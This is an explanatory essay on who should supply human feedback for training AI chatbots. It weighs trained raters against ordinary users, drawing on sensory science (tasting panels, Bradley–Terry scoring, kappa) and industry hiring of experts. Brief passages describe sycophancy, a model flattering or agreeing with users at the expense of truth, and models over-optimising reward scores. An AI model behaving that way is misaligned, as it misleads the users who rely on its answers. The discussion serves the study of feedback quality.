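# Trained expert raters versus ordinary users as the source of human feedback for AI models

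## How human judgments train a model, and who gives them

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. A person reads two answers to the same question and records which is better, and the company uses many thousands of these records to train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers who use it must decide whose judgments to collect. They can pay people they have selected and trained to judge answers by a written guide, hire subject experts such as physicians, programmers or novelists, or collect feedback from the people who use the product. Some argue for trained judges, some for users, and some for giving each a different part of the work. Food companies have had a similar debate for decades over whether trained tasting panels or ordinary consumers should judge a new soup,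 and their discipline, sensory science, has developed methods and experiments for studying the question.

### From two answers to a score

Developers ask people because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so developers start by collecting comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a labeller chooses between them. Some developers offer a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Before training, developers usually reduce ratings on either scale to a simple choice between the two answers. The result is a preference label, one person's record of which of two answers is better. The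 label is relative, so when both answers are wrong, it marks only the less bad one.

Each label covers a single pair, while the developer needs a verdict on answers that nobody has compared. A reward model fills the gap. This is a model trained on human judgments to score answers, whose scores then serve to train another model. In the usual construction, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out, engineers take an existing language model and add a layer that outputs one number instead of text. To fit that number to the labels they need a rule connecting scores with choices, and the most common rule is the Bradley–Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then

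P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the chance that A is preferred is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the labels. For each label, the model receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. The training procedure makes the total penalty over all labels as small as it can. If 73 people in 100 picked A, the best gap between the two scores is about 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, calls this logistic regression on reward differences. Only the gap has meaning, so scores of 102 and 101 give the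 same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. The scores stand in for people's choices and do not measure quality, but the developer still trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The statistician Ralph Bradley, who published the formula with Milton Terry in 1952, came to it through taste tests, as he recalls in *Paired Comparisons* (1982), although Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929. In one of the 1952 examples, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets, and each judged every pairing five times. The first taster chose the three roasts 1, 7 and 7 times; the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The combined counts, 8, 12 and 10, show no clear preference. On the usual statistical test, where a value of about 6 marks a real effect, the pooled difference between the diets scored about 1 and the disagreement between the tasters scored above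 8. Two tasters are very few, but pooling can hide disagreement in a group of any size. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes a standard procedure in which developers pool the choices of many crowd workers into one reward model. Where people's tastes differ, the resulting score depends on who was in the pool.

### Four kinds of judge

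People often discuss "human feedback" without distinguishing between the four groups who give it. These groups differ in what they know and why they are reading the answer.

| Judge | Training as a rater | Professional knowledge of the subject | Own need for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained rater | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Domain expert | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
| Crowd worker | Little | Not necessarily | No |
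| Ordinary user | No | Varies | Yes |

A trained rater is someone a developer or data company selects, teaches and checks against a written guide. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular chatbots. These raters follow long instructions that cover many edge cases, and they spend part of the first weeks of a contract on calibration, learning to use the rating scale in the same way.

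Domain experts bring professional knowledge, which is different from skill in rating. The food industry learned to separate the two. In *Sensory Evaluation Practices*, Stone and Sidel (2004) describe how companies once let a single expert, such as a brewmaster or tea taster, set the standard of quality based on long experience. They harshly criticize this practice because it substituted expertise for data. A brewmaster may know a great deal about brewing and still rate the same beer differently on different days. Whether a physician rates medical answers consistently is likewise uncertain until someone checks.

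Crowd workers do rating tasks for a fee per task, usually through an online platform and with little preparation. Ordinary users come to the product for their own purposes and judge it by how well it serves them. Developers learn from users mostly through user signals, which are signs of a user's reaction such as a thumbs-up, a correction or a continued conversation. Explicit signals are scarce. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sampled sessions with a Chinese assistant, compared with 10,337 cases of a user repeating a question. Indirect signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. For example, a user may share an answer because they like it or to complain about it.

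Most of the confusion comes from the use of crowd workers, who have neither a rater's training nor a user's need. They stand in for users mainly because they are cheap and quick to hire. Many studies framed as "expert versus crowd" therefore do not compare experts with users. If physicians and crowd workers disagree about a medical answer, the result shows what medical knowledge adds to an untrained stranger's judgment, but not whether the physician judges better than the patient who asked.

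Researchers who need a user's view often have to ask an outsider to guess it. For *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), third parties rated conversations as if they had taken part in them. The actual participants gave separate ratings, because nobody knew whether an outsider's ratings reflect what users prefer. The annotators in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) read programmers' messages to a coding assistant and labelled how satisfied each programmer seemed. They did not label whether the assistant's output was correct, because that is very hard to judge without knowing what the programmer wanted.

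Whether a study's judges count as users depends on whose questions they were reading, not on whether they were paid. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, at 14 dollars an hour. The 87 people whose judgments it kept still count as users here, because they compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, some of which drew on their personal details.

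### What sensory science does

Sensory science measures how people respond to the look, smell, taste, feel and sound of products. Companies use it to find out whether a product differs from an existing one, what characteristics people perceive in it, and whether consumers will like it (Lawless, 2013, *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*). Tasters sit in separate booths and receive samples labelled with random three-digit codes, so that neither the brand nor other tasters' expressions influence them. For more detailed work, a company keeps a sensory panel, a small group, often of about ten people, trained to describe and measure a product's taste, smell, texture or look.

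The field has two main kinds of test. An analytic test determines what a product is like, or whether two products differ. In the triangle test, for example, a taster receives three samples, two of them identical, and tries to pick the odd one out. Guessing works a third of the time, so a success rate well above that shows a perceptible difference. A hedonic test measures how much people like a product or which one they prefer. Ares and Varela explain in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing* that the field has traditionally used trained assessors for analytic tests and regular consumers for hedonic ones, a rule they partly dispute. The distinction is also useful for reading AI studies. "Does this summary contain a claim that is missing from the original?" is an analytic question, and "Which summary would you rather have?" is a hedonic one. Raters who are told only to pick the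 better answer could be answering either kind of question.

### Where the comparison with food is weak

Sensory science tests only what the senses perceive, so a taster can judge a soup in a few minutes, while a laboratory checks it for salmonella. The rating of AI answers has no such division of labour built in. An answer may read well yet give a wrong dose or cite a court case that does not exist, and trained raters and users alike may miss the error. Raters may even favour the faulty answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence when the answer is wrong. The most serious gap between the two fields is that a reader may be mistaken in reporting that an answer is correct, whereas a consumer's report of liking a soup is hard to contradict.

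Food tests differ from chatbot ratings in other ways too. Every taster in a test gets the same soup, whereas a chatbot answers one person's question, and the quality of the answer depends on what that person wanted. A food company's managers use a panel's report to make a decision, while a reward model's scores become the target of further training. Lambert and colleagues note that this training can overshoot, with the model's text continuing to change after its scores stop rising. The evidence from food is therefore most useful for showing how consistently people judge, how they use a scale, and how practice affects them. It offers little help in judging whether people catch false statements.

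### Noise, bias and kappa

Human judgments go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. One is noise, or random inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%), compared with about half expected by chance. They repeated strong preferences more often (34 of 46) than slight ones (17 of 29), and the researchers tested their reward model only on the strong ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a single label can be unreliable even when the judge is the user.

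Taste ratings are noisy as well. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) used untrained tasters' ratings of how closely 215 plant-based foods resembled the animal products they imitate, with at least 100 ratings for each food. Given two foods of the same type, the median taster ranked them in the same order as the panel's average 65% of the time. Unlike the 68%, this figure measures agreement with other people rather than with oneself, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in palate. More judges help in either case, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Thomas and colleagues put the reliability of their averaged rankings at 82.5%, well above that of a single taster.

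Rater bias is a systematic lean in the judgments, so adding more raters does not cancel it out. If 70 raters in 100 choose the longer of two answers that are equally good, hiring another thousand raters of the same kind will make the 70% estimate more precise but will not move it towards 50%, the correct figure for answers of equal quality. A reward model trained on these judgments will learn to score the longer answer about 0.85 higher. Lambert names length and formatting among the known biases and considers them comparatively easy to detect and correct. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, is harder, because developers will not usually think to mention people's liking for agreement in the labelling instructions. Lambert also relays a question from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether the person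 who wrote the prompt should also label the answers, as is always the case with ordinary users.

To find out how far raters agree, researchers often report kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With p_o for the observed share of agreement and p_e for the share that chance would produce,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two raters each mark 80 of 100 answers as acceptable and give the same verdict on 84. Two people who accepted 80% of answers at random would agree on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Kappa is undefined when both raters put every item in the same category, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in *PairPref* (2026), where two annotators checked 400 stated preferences and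 both marked every one as still valid.

A high kappa also doesn't show that raters are right, since two raters who share a bias toward long answers will often agree. For *PersonaCUABench* (2026), two people rated 990 results from AI agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, judging from the record without seeing the full original task. They agreed moderately with an automated judge that was also outside the conversation, with kappas of 0.52 and 0.60, and less well with a simulated user that had access to the full need. The simulated user's ratings better separated the agents' successes from their failures.

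## The case for trained raters

Supporters of trained raters treat judging as a form of measurement. They argue that a developer should not train a model on the verdicts of untested people, just as a laboratory would not publish temperatures from an untested thermometer. In sensory science, a panel that describes a food must be consistent and sensitive enough "to act as an instrument", according to *Review on characteristics of trained sensory panels in food science* (Djekic, Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021).

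A reward model learns whatever helps it predict the labels. A label may reflect the quality of the two answers, but it may also reflect the rater's tiredness, the order in which the answers appeared, or the rater's own idea of what "better" means. The label alone doesn't show which, so the developer has to test the rater, for example by showing the same pair twice, comparing the rater's judgment with other people's, or including a pair for which the better answer is already known. Developers can test trained raters this way because they choose what the raters see. A user who clicks thumbs-down has judged one answer to a private question, usually once, so the developer has little to check the click against.

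None of this implies that trained raters have better taste. A trained panel can find that a soup is very salty without knowing whether anyone wants it that way. Supporters of trained raters promise only that the error in their judgments has been measured. Whether training also makes people more accurate is a question for experiments.

### How a food company builds a panel

The international standard for selecting and training tasters is ISO 8586, whose current edition dates from 2023. Recruiters first check things such as allergies, free time and the ability to describe a sensation. If a study depends on colour, as some meat studies do, candidates may also have to pass a colour blindness test. Recruiters then test acuity, often with the triangle test, in which candidates pick the odd one out of three samples. Someone who guesses on 12 triangles will get four right on average and has only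 about a 2% chance of getting eight or more, so 12 trials separate tasters from guessers fairly well. About 30% of volunteers fail such screening, according to Stone and Sidel's textbook.

The people who pass still lack a shared vocabulary. *Development of a Sensory Flavor Lexicon for Mushrooms* (Chun, Chambers and Han, 2020) describes how six tasters at Kansas State University developed one. Each taster first tried a range of mushrooms alone and made notes. The panel leader then led a discussion in which the six agreed on terms, defined them, and removed duplicates. After four 90-minute sessions they had 27 terms, including "potato", "cardboard", "new leather" and "old leather".

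A taster cannot tell from a definition of "old leather" how strong the flavour must be to earn a given score. The panel therefore chose foods or chemicals to illustrate the flavours and scored these reference samples from 0 (none) to 15 (extremely strong), in half-point steps. A taster who is unsure of a score can calibrate it by going back to the reference and comparing. Written guides for rating AI answers have no exact equivalent, although worked examples with agreed scores come close.

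Practice takes up most of the time. The six mushroom tasters had each completed 120 hours of training on a broad range of foods and had more than 1,000 hours of testing experience. The training was long even for this field, where Djekic and colleagues found recommendations ranging from 10 hours to over 100. The panel then spent 24 more sessions scoring the mushrooms and the broths made from them. They scored each sample three times, in random order.

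The panel found little umami, the savoury taste of broth and aged cheese, in several kinds of mushroom, including Wood Ear and Clamshell. This contradicted a common belief, based on earlier work on a few species, that all mushrooms have it. A survey asking people how much they like mushrooms would hardly have revealed this. The finding rests on the scores of six tasters, though, and Chun and colleagues had no chemical measurements of the same samples to compare with those scores.

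### The tests a panel has to pass

Sensory scientists test trained panels because hours of practice do not show that a panel works. ISO 11132, the standard for these tests, has four criteria: tasters should tell products apart, agree with one another, repeat their own scores within a session, and repeat them across sessions. The standard recommends a trial with three or four products, at least eight attributes and two or three sessions. The panel should find a significant difference between at least two of the products.

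López-López, Sánchez-Gómez and colleagues (2019), in *Panel and Panelist Performance in the Sensory Evaluation of Black Ripe Olives*, published results of this kind in unusual detail. Their panel consisted of 14 staff members of a Spanish food research institute, all with long experience of table olives, though less of black ones. They practised for an hour twice a week for two months and spent another month getting used to the scale. They then scored eight samples on 33 descriptors, from skin colour to saltiness, in three separate sessions. The researchers' analysis splits each score into parts:

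score = sample + taster + session + interactions between these

The researchers want to measure the sample part. The taster part is large if some people score everything higher than others do, and the session part is large if the whole panel's scores shift from one day to the next. An interaction between taster and sample means that people disagree about how the olives differ. This is more serious than a general habit of scoring high, which researchers can subtract.

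The researchers tested each taster by checking whether their scores varied more between samples than between repeat tastings of the same sample. Suppose a taster rates the saltiness of one olive at 7, 7 and 8 in three sessions and another olive at 3, 4 and 3. The four-point gap between the olives is much larger than the variation between sessions, so this taster can tell them apart. A taster who gives 7, 3 and 5 to one olive and 4, 6 and 5 to the other averages 5 on both, so these scores don't distinguish the olives.

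The panel as a whole distinguished the samples on 12 of the 33 descriptors, mostly those for colour and texture, and its scores showed no overall shift between sessions. Individual tasters, however, used the scale differently on every descriptor, and on many they disagreed about how the samples compared: one taster gave the highest score for skin redness to a sample that another ranked second from the bottom. Three of the 14 showed no ability to tell the samples apart, and López-López and colleagues suggested retraining or replacing them. Black olives are bland and there were only three tastings, so a competent taster could fail this test through bad luck. But these were experienced people with three months of preparation, and without the analysis their scores would have counted as much as anyone else's.

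The same data show why a panel needs more than one kind of test. The researchers ranked the tasters by how well they told samples apart and by how closely they agreed with the panel's average. The tasters who came second, third and fourth for telling samples apart came twelfth, eleventh and tenth for agreement. Two of the three who could not tell the samples apart came eighth and ninth for agreement, so selecting on agreement alone would have favoured them over three of the four tasters who were best at it.

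### Screening and reviewing the people who rate AI answers

Raters who guess make a reward model understate clear differences between answers. If competent raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry rule sets the two scores 2.2 apart. If people who choose at random replace three in ten of those raters, A's share falls to 78% and the gap to 1.3. The model still ranks A first, but collecting more labels from the same mix of people does not restore the gap. Supporters of trained raters therefore want to find the guessers before collecting the labels.

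OpenAI used an entrance test to choose raters for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked model answers by quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. The pass mark was about 75% agreement on both tasks. The researchers also graded candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts.

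This procedure resembles the agreement test for tasters, but it compares candidates with the researchers' labels instead of the panel's average. It has the same weakness seen in the olive data, because a candidate who noticed an error that the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it. The test also did not produce unusually high agreement. The screened labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with about 77% for a separate group that OpenAI had hired without the test.

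More recent projects describe elaborate checks on the work itself. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) used 29 professional annotators, all university graduates, to build a set of preference labels and a benchmark for Chinese-language reward models. Each annotator completed about 40 three-answer comparisons in an eight-hour day. That left about 12 minutes per comparison, enough time to look up facts with any tool they liked. The annotators first scored each answer on set criteria, then ranked the answers, and finally checked the ranking against the scores.

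Two annotators labeled each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. If they fell short, they discussed the differences using the written guide rather than their own preferences. They escalated cases they could not settle, if necessary to the engineers who developed the algorithms. One team of reviewers then checked 30% of the labels, a second team also checked 30%, and the researchers validated the result. The reviewers' own work included samples whose answers the teams had already agreed on, which would have exposed a reviewer who approved everything. These samples guard against carelessness but not against an error all the teams shared.

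Even with this process, many judgments were inconsistent. Different annotators compared overlapping groups of answers to the same prompt, and their verdicts sometimes formed a loop, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Wen and colleagues treated the answers in such a loop as equally good. About 20% of the human judgments conflicted with the final rankings on prompts from public datasets, and about 22% on real users' prompts. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model doing the same job, the figures were 26% and 32%. The professionals also tended to favour the longer of two answers when their lengths differed moderately.

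A small number of carefully checked labels can help improve a much larger dataset, which matters because careful checking is slow. Human annotators supplied only about a tenth of the comparisons in the project's training set. GPT-4o supplied the rest, and the researchers used a reward model trained on the human labels to filter out GPT-4o's inconsistent ones. The final reward model agreed with the benchmark's human rankings on 83% of comparisons for real users' prompts, against 75% for the best existing model. But annotators following the same procedure had labelled both the benchmark and the human part of the training data, so some of the advantage may reflect shared labelling conventions.

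### What experts add, and what they cost

Some answers are too specialised for a graduate with 12 minutes and a search engine to check. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests how well AI models judge answers to questions about images. The researchers needed people who could assess university-level work in 30 subjects, so they recruited experts through the data company Surge AI at 250 dollars an hour. The experts read answers that had reached the right result and judged whether the reasoning was also sound. Based on these judgments, the researchers discarded 40% of the samples, all of which would have passed if raters had only compared the final answer with a key.

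For general questions, three annotators judged whether each answer was correct and, as a separate question, which of the two was better. In early trials, all three agreed on correctness in 61% of cases. Some annotators were objecting to points nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. Unanimous agreement on correctness then rose to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

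The improvement came from defining the task better, just as the mushroom tasters had to agree on what "old leather" meant. It came partly from narrowing the question, since people agree more when they stop reporting doubtful errors. The figures also include agreement by chance. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, and three people who leaned towards "correct" would be unanimous more often. Still, the researchers could see the problem only because they had several people judge the same item and looked at where they differed.

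At 250 dollars an hour, three experts who each spent 12 minutes on an answer would cost 150 dollars in total. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, who compared answers to their own questions, received 14 dollars an hour, so an hour of an expert's time costs as much as about 18 hours of a user's. If random error were the only problem, averaging 18 independent user judgments would divide the typical error by the square root of 18, or about 4.2, so one expert's error would have to be less than a quarter the size of a user's to justify the price. But averaging does not reveal a flaw in a proof that most readers miss, so the case for paying experts is strongest where only they can see the errors.

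### The industry's turn to specialists

Some AI companies have acted on this reasoning. On 12 September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed at least 500 generalist AI tutors, its name for the workers who prepare and label training data for its chatbot Grok, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. It also announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. The annotation team, xAI's largest, shrank from 1,500 people to about 1,000, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*.

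Around the same time, xAI tested its tutors on subjects including coding, finance and medicine, as well as the chatbot's personality and a category named "shitposters and doomscrollers", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff*. Some of the tests ran on a platform for assessing programmers and others on Google Forms. More than 100 workers replied to the announcement with questions and concerns. A sensory scientist would also want to know whether a tutor would give the same answer the same rating a week later, which a test of medical knowledge does not measure.

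xAI has since advertised for accountants, scientists, comedians and a range of finance professionals. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* lists bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts, whose job was to teach Grok to work through problems such as distressed investing. In June 2026 the company paused this hiring. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) cited people with knowledge of the matter and described the pause as a potential shift in how xAI develops its technology.

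xAI's hiring pause is poor evidence that the company had lost faith in specialists. Bloomberg's sources did not expect the pause to be permanent and said that applicants had overwhelmed the recruiters (Bhowmik, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*). The company had also made further layoffs in March and lost two managers who ran specialist training. Within a week of the first report of the pause, xAI was looking for Chinese tutors (Liang, 2026, *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*). On 8 June it named a new head for the team, which still included hundreds of experts (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team*).

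Most of xAI's rivals hire such people through outside firms. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported. One of these firms, Mercor, finds doctors, lawyers and engineers to teach and grade models. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

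According to the feature, ordinary ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were not reliable enough for serious work. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test code by running it. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. In terms of sensory evaluation, the experts are writing the vocabulary and preparing the reference samples, and other people or models may do the scoring.

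This spending shows what the companies believe, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, because hiring specialists does not test whether models trained on their judgments are better than models trained on generalists' judgments. The spending also concerns domain experts more than trained raters.

### Panels trained in name only

The evidence most awkward for this position comes from food science itself. Djekic and colleagues examined 174 articles indexed in 2020 or 2021 from 16 food journals. After excluding panels described as untrained or semi-trained, they had 179 that the articles described as trained. They then checked whether the articles gave the information a reader would need to believe that description.

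| Information | Share of the 179 panels with no data |
|---|---|
| Number of panelists | 3% |
| Number of repeat tastings | 24% |
| Age of panelists | 59% |
| Number of training sessions | 72% |
| Total length of training | 81% |

For 44% of the panels, the articles mentioned only earlier experience or competence, without details. Only about 12% of the articles reported validating the training by confirming, before the study, that the panel could do its job. (One sentence in the review reverses this figure, but the abstract and the surrounding text support it.) About a fifth reported any check on performance. Twelve articles referred readers to an earlier paper for details of the panel, and when the reviewers checked, they found papers that referred to still older ones. In 16% of the articles, researchers used trained panels for tests of liking, which should be done with consumers.

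If panels work this way, the contrast between tested judges and untested users is mostly imaginary. A developer who cites sensory science in favour of trained raters would be relying on the reputation of a method that food researchers themselves often skip.

The review does not establish quite that much, because it counts only what authors reported, and a panel may have trained for months without anyone mentioning it. Djekic and colleagues also deliberately excluded two specialist sensory journals because articles there explain their methods much better. They cite an earlier review of descriptive studies from 2010 to 2015 in which fewer than 20% omitted the length of training. Supporters of trained raters can also reply that their argument depends on the tests, not on what a panel is called, and that an unvalidated panel is just another unchecked instrument. The reply is sound, but it means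 that the words "trained" and "expert" in a paper or an advertisement are almost worthless as evidence without the test results.

Commercial AI data work gives similar reasons for caution. The Chinese feature follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Managers halted the project two days after Katya started and later cancelled it. Katya's next assignment was to rate real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well it followed instructions. The introductory video call was scheduled for a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing, and Katya then worked until it was impossible to stay awake. One worker's account cannot represent an industry, but Katya had far less time to prepare than the olive tasters, who had three months.

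Pay is an unreliable guide too. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. The roles may differ a great deal, which is a reason to ask what a company means when it calls its raters experts.

Research teams disclose more. Wen and colleagues give their annotators' number, education and pace of work and describe every stage of review. Yasunaga and colleagues report the pay and the levels of agreement before and after they changed the instructions. But in describing the annotation, neither team reports the hours of training, the number of candidates who failed, or how often annotators gave the same verdict when they judged a comparison twice. Measuring this consistency would take little time. At 40 comparisons a day,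 each of the 29 annotators could judge a full day's earlier work again in one extra day.

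## The case for ordinary users

Advocates of relying on ordinary users argue that a company makes a product for the people who use it, so the developer is trying to predict their judgment. A trained rater's verdict is useful only if it helps with that prediction. A tasting panel, for example, could pass every test in ISO 11132 and still have no idea which soup people will buy again. On this view, when raters and users disagree about which answer is better, the raters are wrong.

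Sensory scientists largely accept that ordinary consumers should judge how much people like a product. Trained tasters learn to set their own preferences aside, and a panel of ten is too small to represent a market. The disagreement is about analytic tests, such as reporting how sour or creamy a product is. If ordinary people can do those too, a company has much less reason to keep a trained panel.

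### Moskowitz's challenge

Defenders of trained panels traditionally argued that experts have sharper senses, give more reliable scores and cost less. In *EXPERTS VERSUS CONSUMERS*, Moskowitz (1996) compared the two groups. Experts rated 37 sauces from 1 to 9, and consumers rated the same sauces for the same attributes from 0 to 100. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated. The different scales don't affect this result, because a correlation depends only on whether the sauces that one group scored high also got high scores from the other. Moskowitz concluded that consumers can validly rate the sensory side of a product and that companies should let them.

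The result does not fully support the conclusion. The study compares the averages of two groups, which hide a lot of individual inconsistency, so it cannot show that any one consumer is reliable. Two groups will also agree more easily about which of 37 sauces is the thickest than about whether two batches of one sauce differ. Two other food scientists, Dugle in 1997 and Hough in 1998, strongly criticized the article, and according to Ares and Varela, it started a debate that was still going on twenty years later.

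In a French study, *Dire le goût* ("Putting taste into words"), Teil (1996) compared how experts and consumers describe cheese and found no correlation between the two sets of descriptions. Yet Teil warned against calling the consumers incompetent, since their descriptions were rich and fell into recognizable styles. This finding and Moskowitz's from the same year can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Moskowitz's two groups rated the same list of attributes, and people may well agree on how much of a named quality a food has while choosing quite different words to describe it on their own.

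### Tasks that suit untrained people

By 2017 Ares and Varela thought that much of consumers' supposed incompetence came from the task they were given. Researchers had been giving untrained people intensity scales designed for trained panels, without the reference samples or months of practice that panels get. In one experiment with vanilla milk desserts, most consumers could not use such a scale to show how the textures differed, and their ratings of "creaminess" varied widely. But their average scores showed the same significant differences as a trained panel's.

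Ranking avoids part of the difficulty. Suppose one person scores three desserts 8, 7 and 9 for creaminess and another scores them 4, 1 and 7. Their scores differ widely, but both people rank the third dessert first and the second last. Other methods also avoid scores. Consumers can sort products into groups, or tick every word on a list that applies. If 60 people in 100 tick "bitter" for one coffee and 20 tick it for another, the researcher has found a difference in bitterness without asking anyone to score it. In projective mapping, people arrange products on a flat surface by similarity. Encyclopedia.pub's *Sensory Descriptive Tests* lists this task as suitable for both trained panelists and untrained consumers. Ares and Varela report that these methods usually give results comparable to a trained panel's, and that consumer panels give repeatable results when researchers look at the whole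 group.

Choosing between two AI answers is already a task of this kind, since it needs no scale. But the problem of "creaminess" remains, because two users who choose the same answer may mean different things by "better".

Ares and Varela also hold that a little practice can greatly improve consumers' performance, but one of the studies they cite supports this only modestly. In *Does a familiarization step influence results from a TCATA task?* (Jaeger, Beresford and colleagues, 2017), about 100 people in each of three studies ate dried apricots, peanuts or milk chocolate and ticked words for the sensations as they came and went. Practicing first made no systematic difference to the resulting curves and only slightly improved people's ability to tell the samples apart.

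Whether the claim about cost holds depends on how often a company needs the data. Companies that want a description every day or every month do best with a standing panel. But in Ares and Varela's experience, several large companies need a description of a given product only a few times a year, and small firms often cannot afford a panel.

Ares and Varela leave some work to trained tasters. No company could assemble consumers to check every batch before it leaves the factory, and some consumers miss defects or even like them. Trained tasters are also better with subtle differences, and developers can use their intensity scores to work out more precisely what to change in a recipe. Outside such cases, Ares and Varela wrote that the debate had "already come to an end". The journal then published commentaries on their article, including Symoneaux (2017), *Trained panelists versus consumers for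 sensory description*. In their reply (Ares and Varela, 2017), they counted six commentaries and said they had achieved their main objective because they had fueled the debate.

### Tests that resemble real use

A test has ecological validity if it resembles the situation its results are supposed to describe. Ares and Varela think panels give up too much of this resemblance for control, and their best example is espresso.

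Two machines can make espresso with very different crema, the foam on top, from the same coffee. A trained panel, practised at separating one sensation from another, may find the two cups equally bitter. Consumers may find one much too bitter, because the foam changes how the coffee feels in the mouth, which affects how bitter it seems. The panel may never taste the foam, since researchers often pour many servings into a thermos to keep the samples uniform and warm. The panel's report then accurately describes the coffee in the thermos but does not help explain why customers reject the espresso.

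Other routine precautions have similar effects. Researchers cut the crust off bread, melt and remould chocolate to hide the brand, and serve food under red light so that its colour does not affect judgments of flavour. A panel may also drop an attribute from its scorecard because every product has about the same amount of it, although a faint off-note they all share could be what puts people off. Even the triangle test is artificial, because people rarely taste two batches together and instead compare today's with their memory of the last one.

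Raters of AI answers work under similar precautions. Wen and colleagues' annotators worked slowly through set criteria, whereas a user may skim an answer on a phone in the middle of a task. An answer can do well on accuracy, clarity and completeness separately and still bury the one line the user needed. That part of the espresso argument seems to carry over. But people can also be careless under realistic conditions. Ares and Varela note that consumers usually spend little time or thought on judging a food before they choose it. A soup company wants to know their hasty impression because it decides the sale, but haste may be a problem when users are judging advice about a medicine.

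A realistic test also needs participants who represent the product's users. Ares and Varela complain that many "consumer panels" in published research consist of students, and that companies often test products on their own employees. They cite a 2015 study in which results from people in food science and from the product's target consumers differed enough to mislead a developer. Using crowd workers in place of a chatbot's users carries the same risk.

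### When a model needs its users' agreement

In AI, the argument for ordinary users often comes with a condition. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that when users have to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test the model on data that represent those users' preferences. Their examples are filters for toxic language and summaries that pick out a text's main points. A filter that follows an expert definition of toxicity will still fail a forum if it keeps removing posts that members think should stay.

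Kraus and Kroll, who work at the technology company Cisco, distinguish two kinds of disagreement between users. Some comes from poor method, and better labelling practice can reduce it. The rest reflects real differences between people, which they think a developer should keep and use. They therefore don't treat every user label as good enough. Suppose a forum's members split 60 to 40 over whether a joke is offensive. If the same people split the same way a week later, the members really do disagree, but if half of them have changed sides, the question was probably unclear. Telling the two apart requires repeat judgments, so this version of the case for ordinary users relies on methods used by those who favour trained raters.

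The case for ordinary users applies only to questions where their agreement matters. A tax calculation is correct whether or not the taxpayer agrees with it, and a model trained on taxpayers' preferences about sums would be bad at arithmetic.

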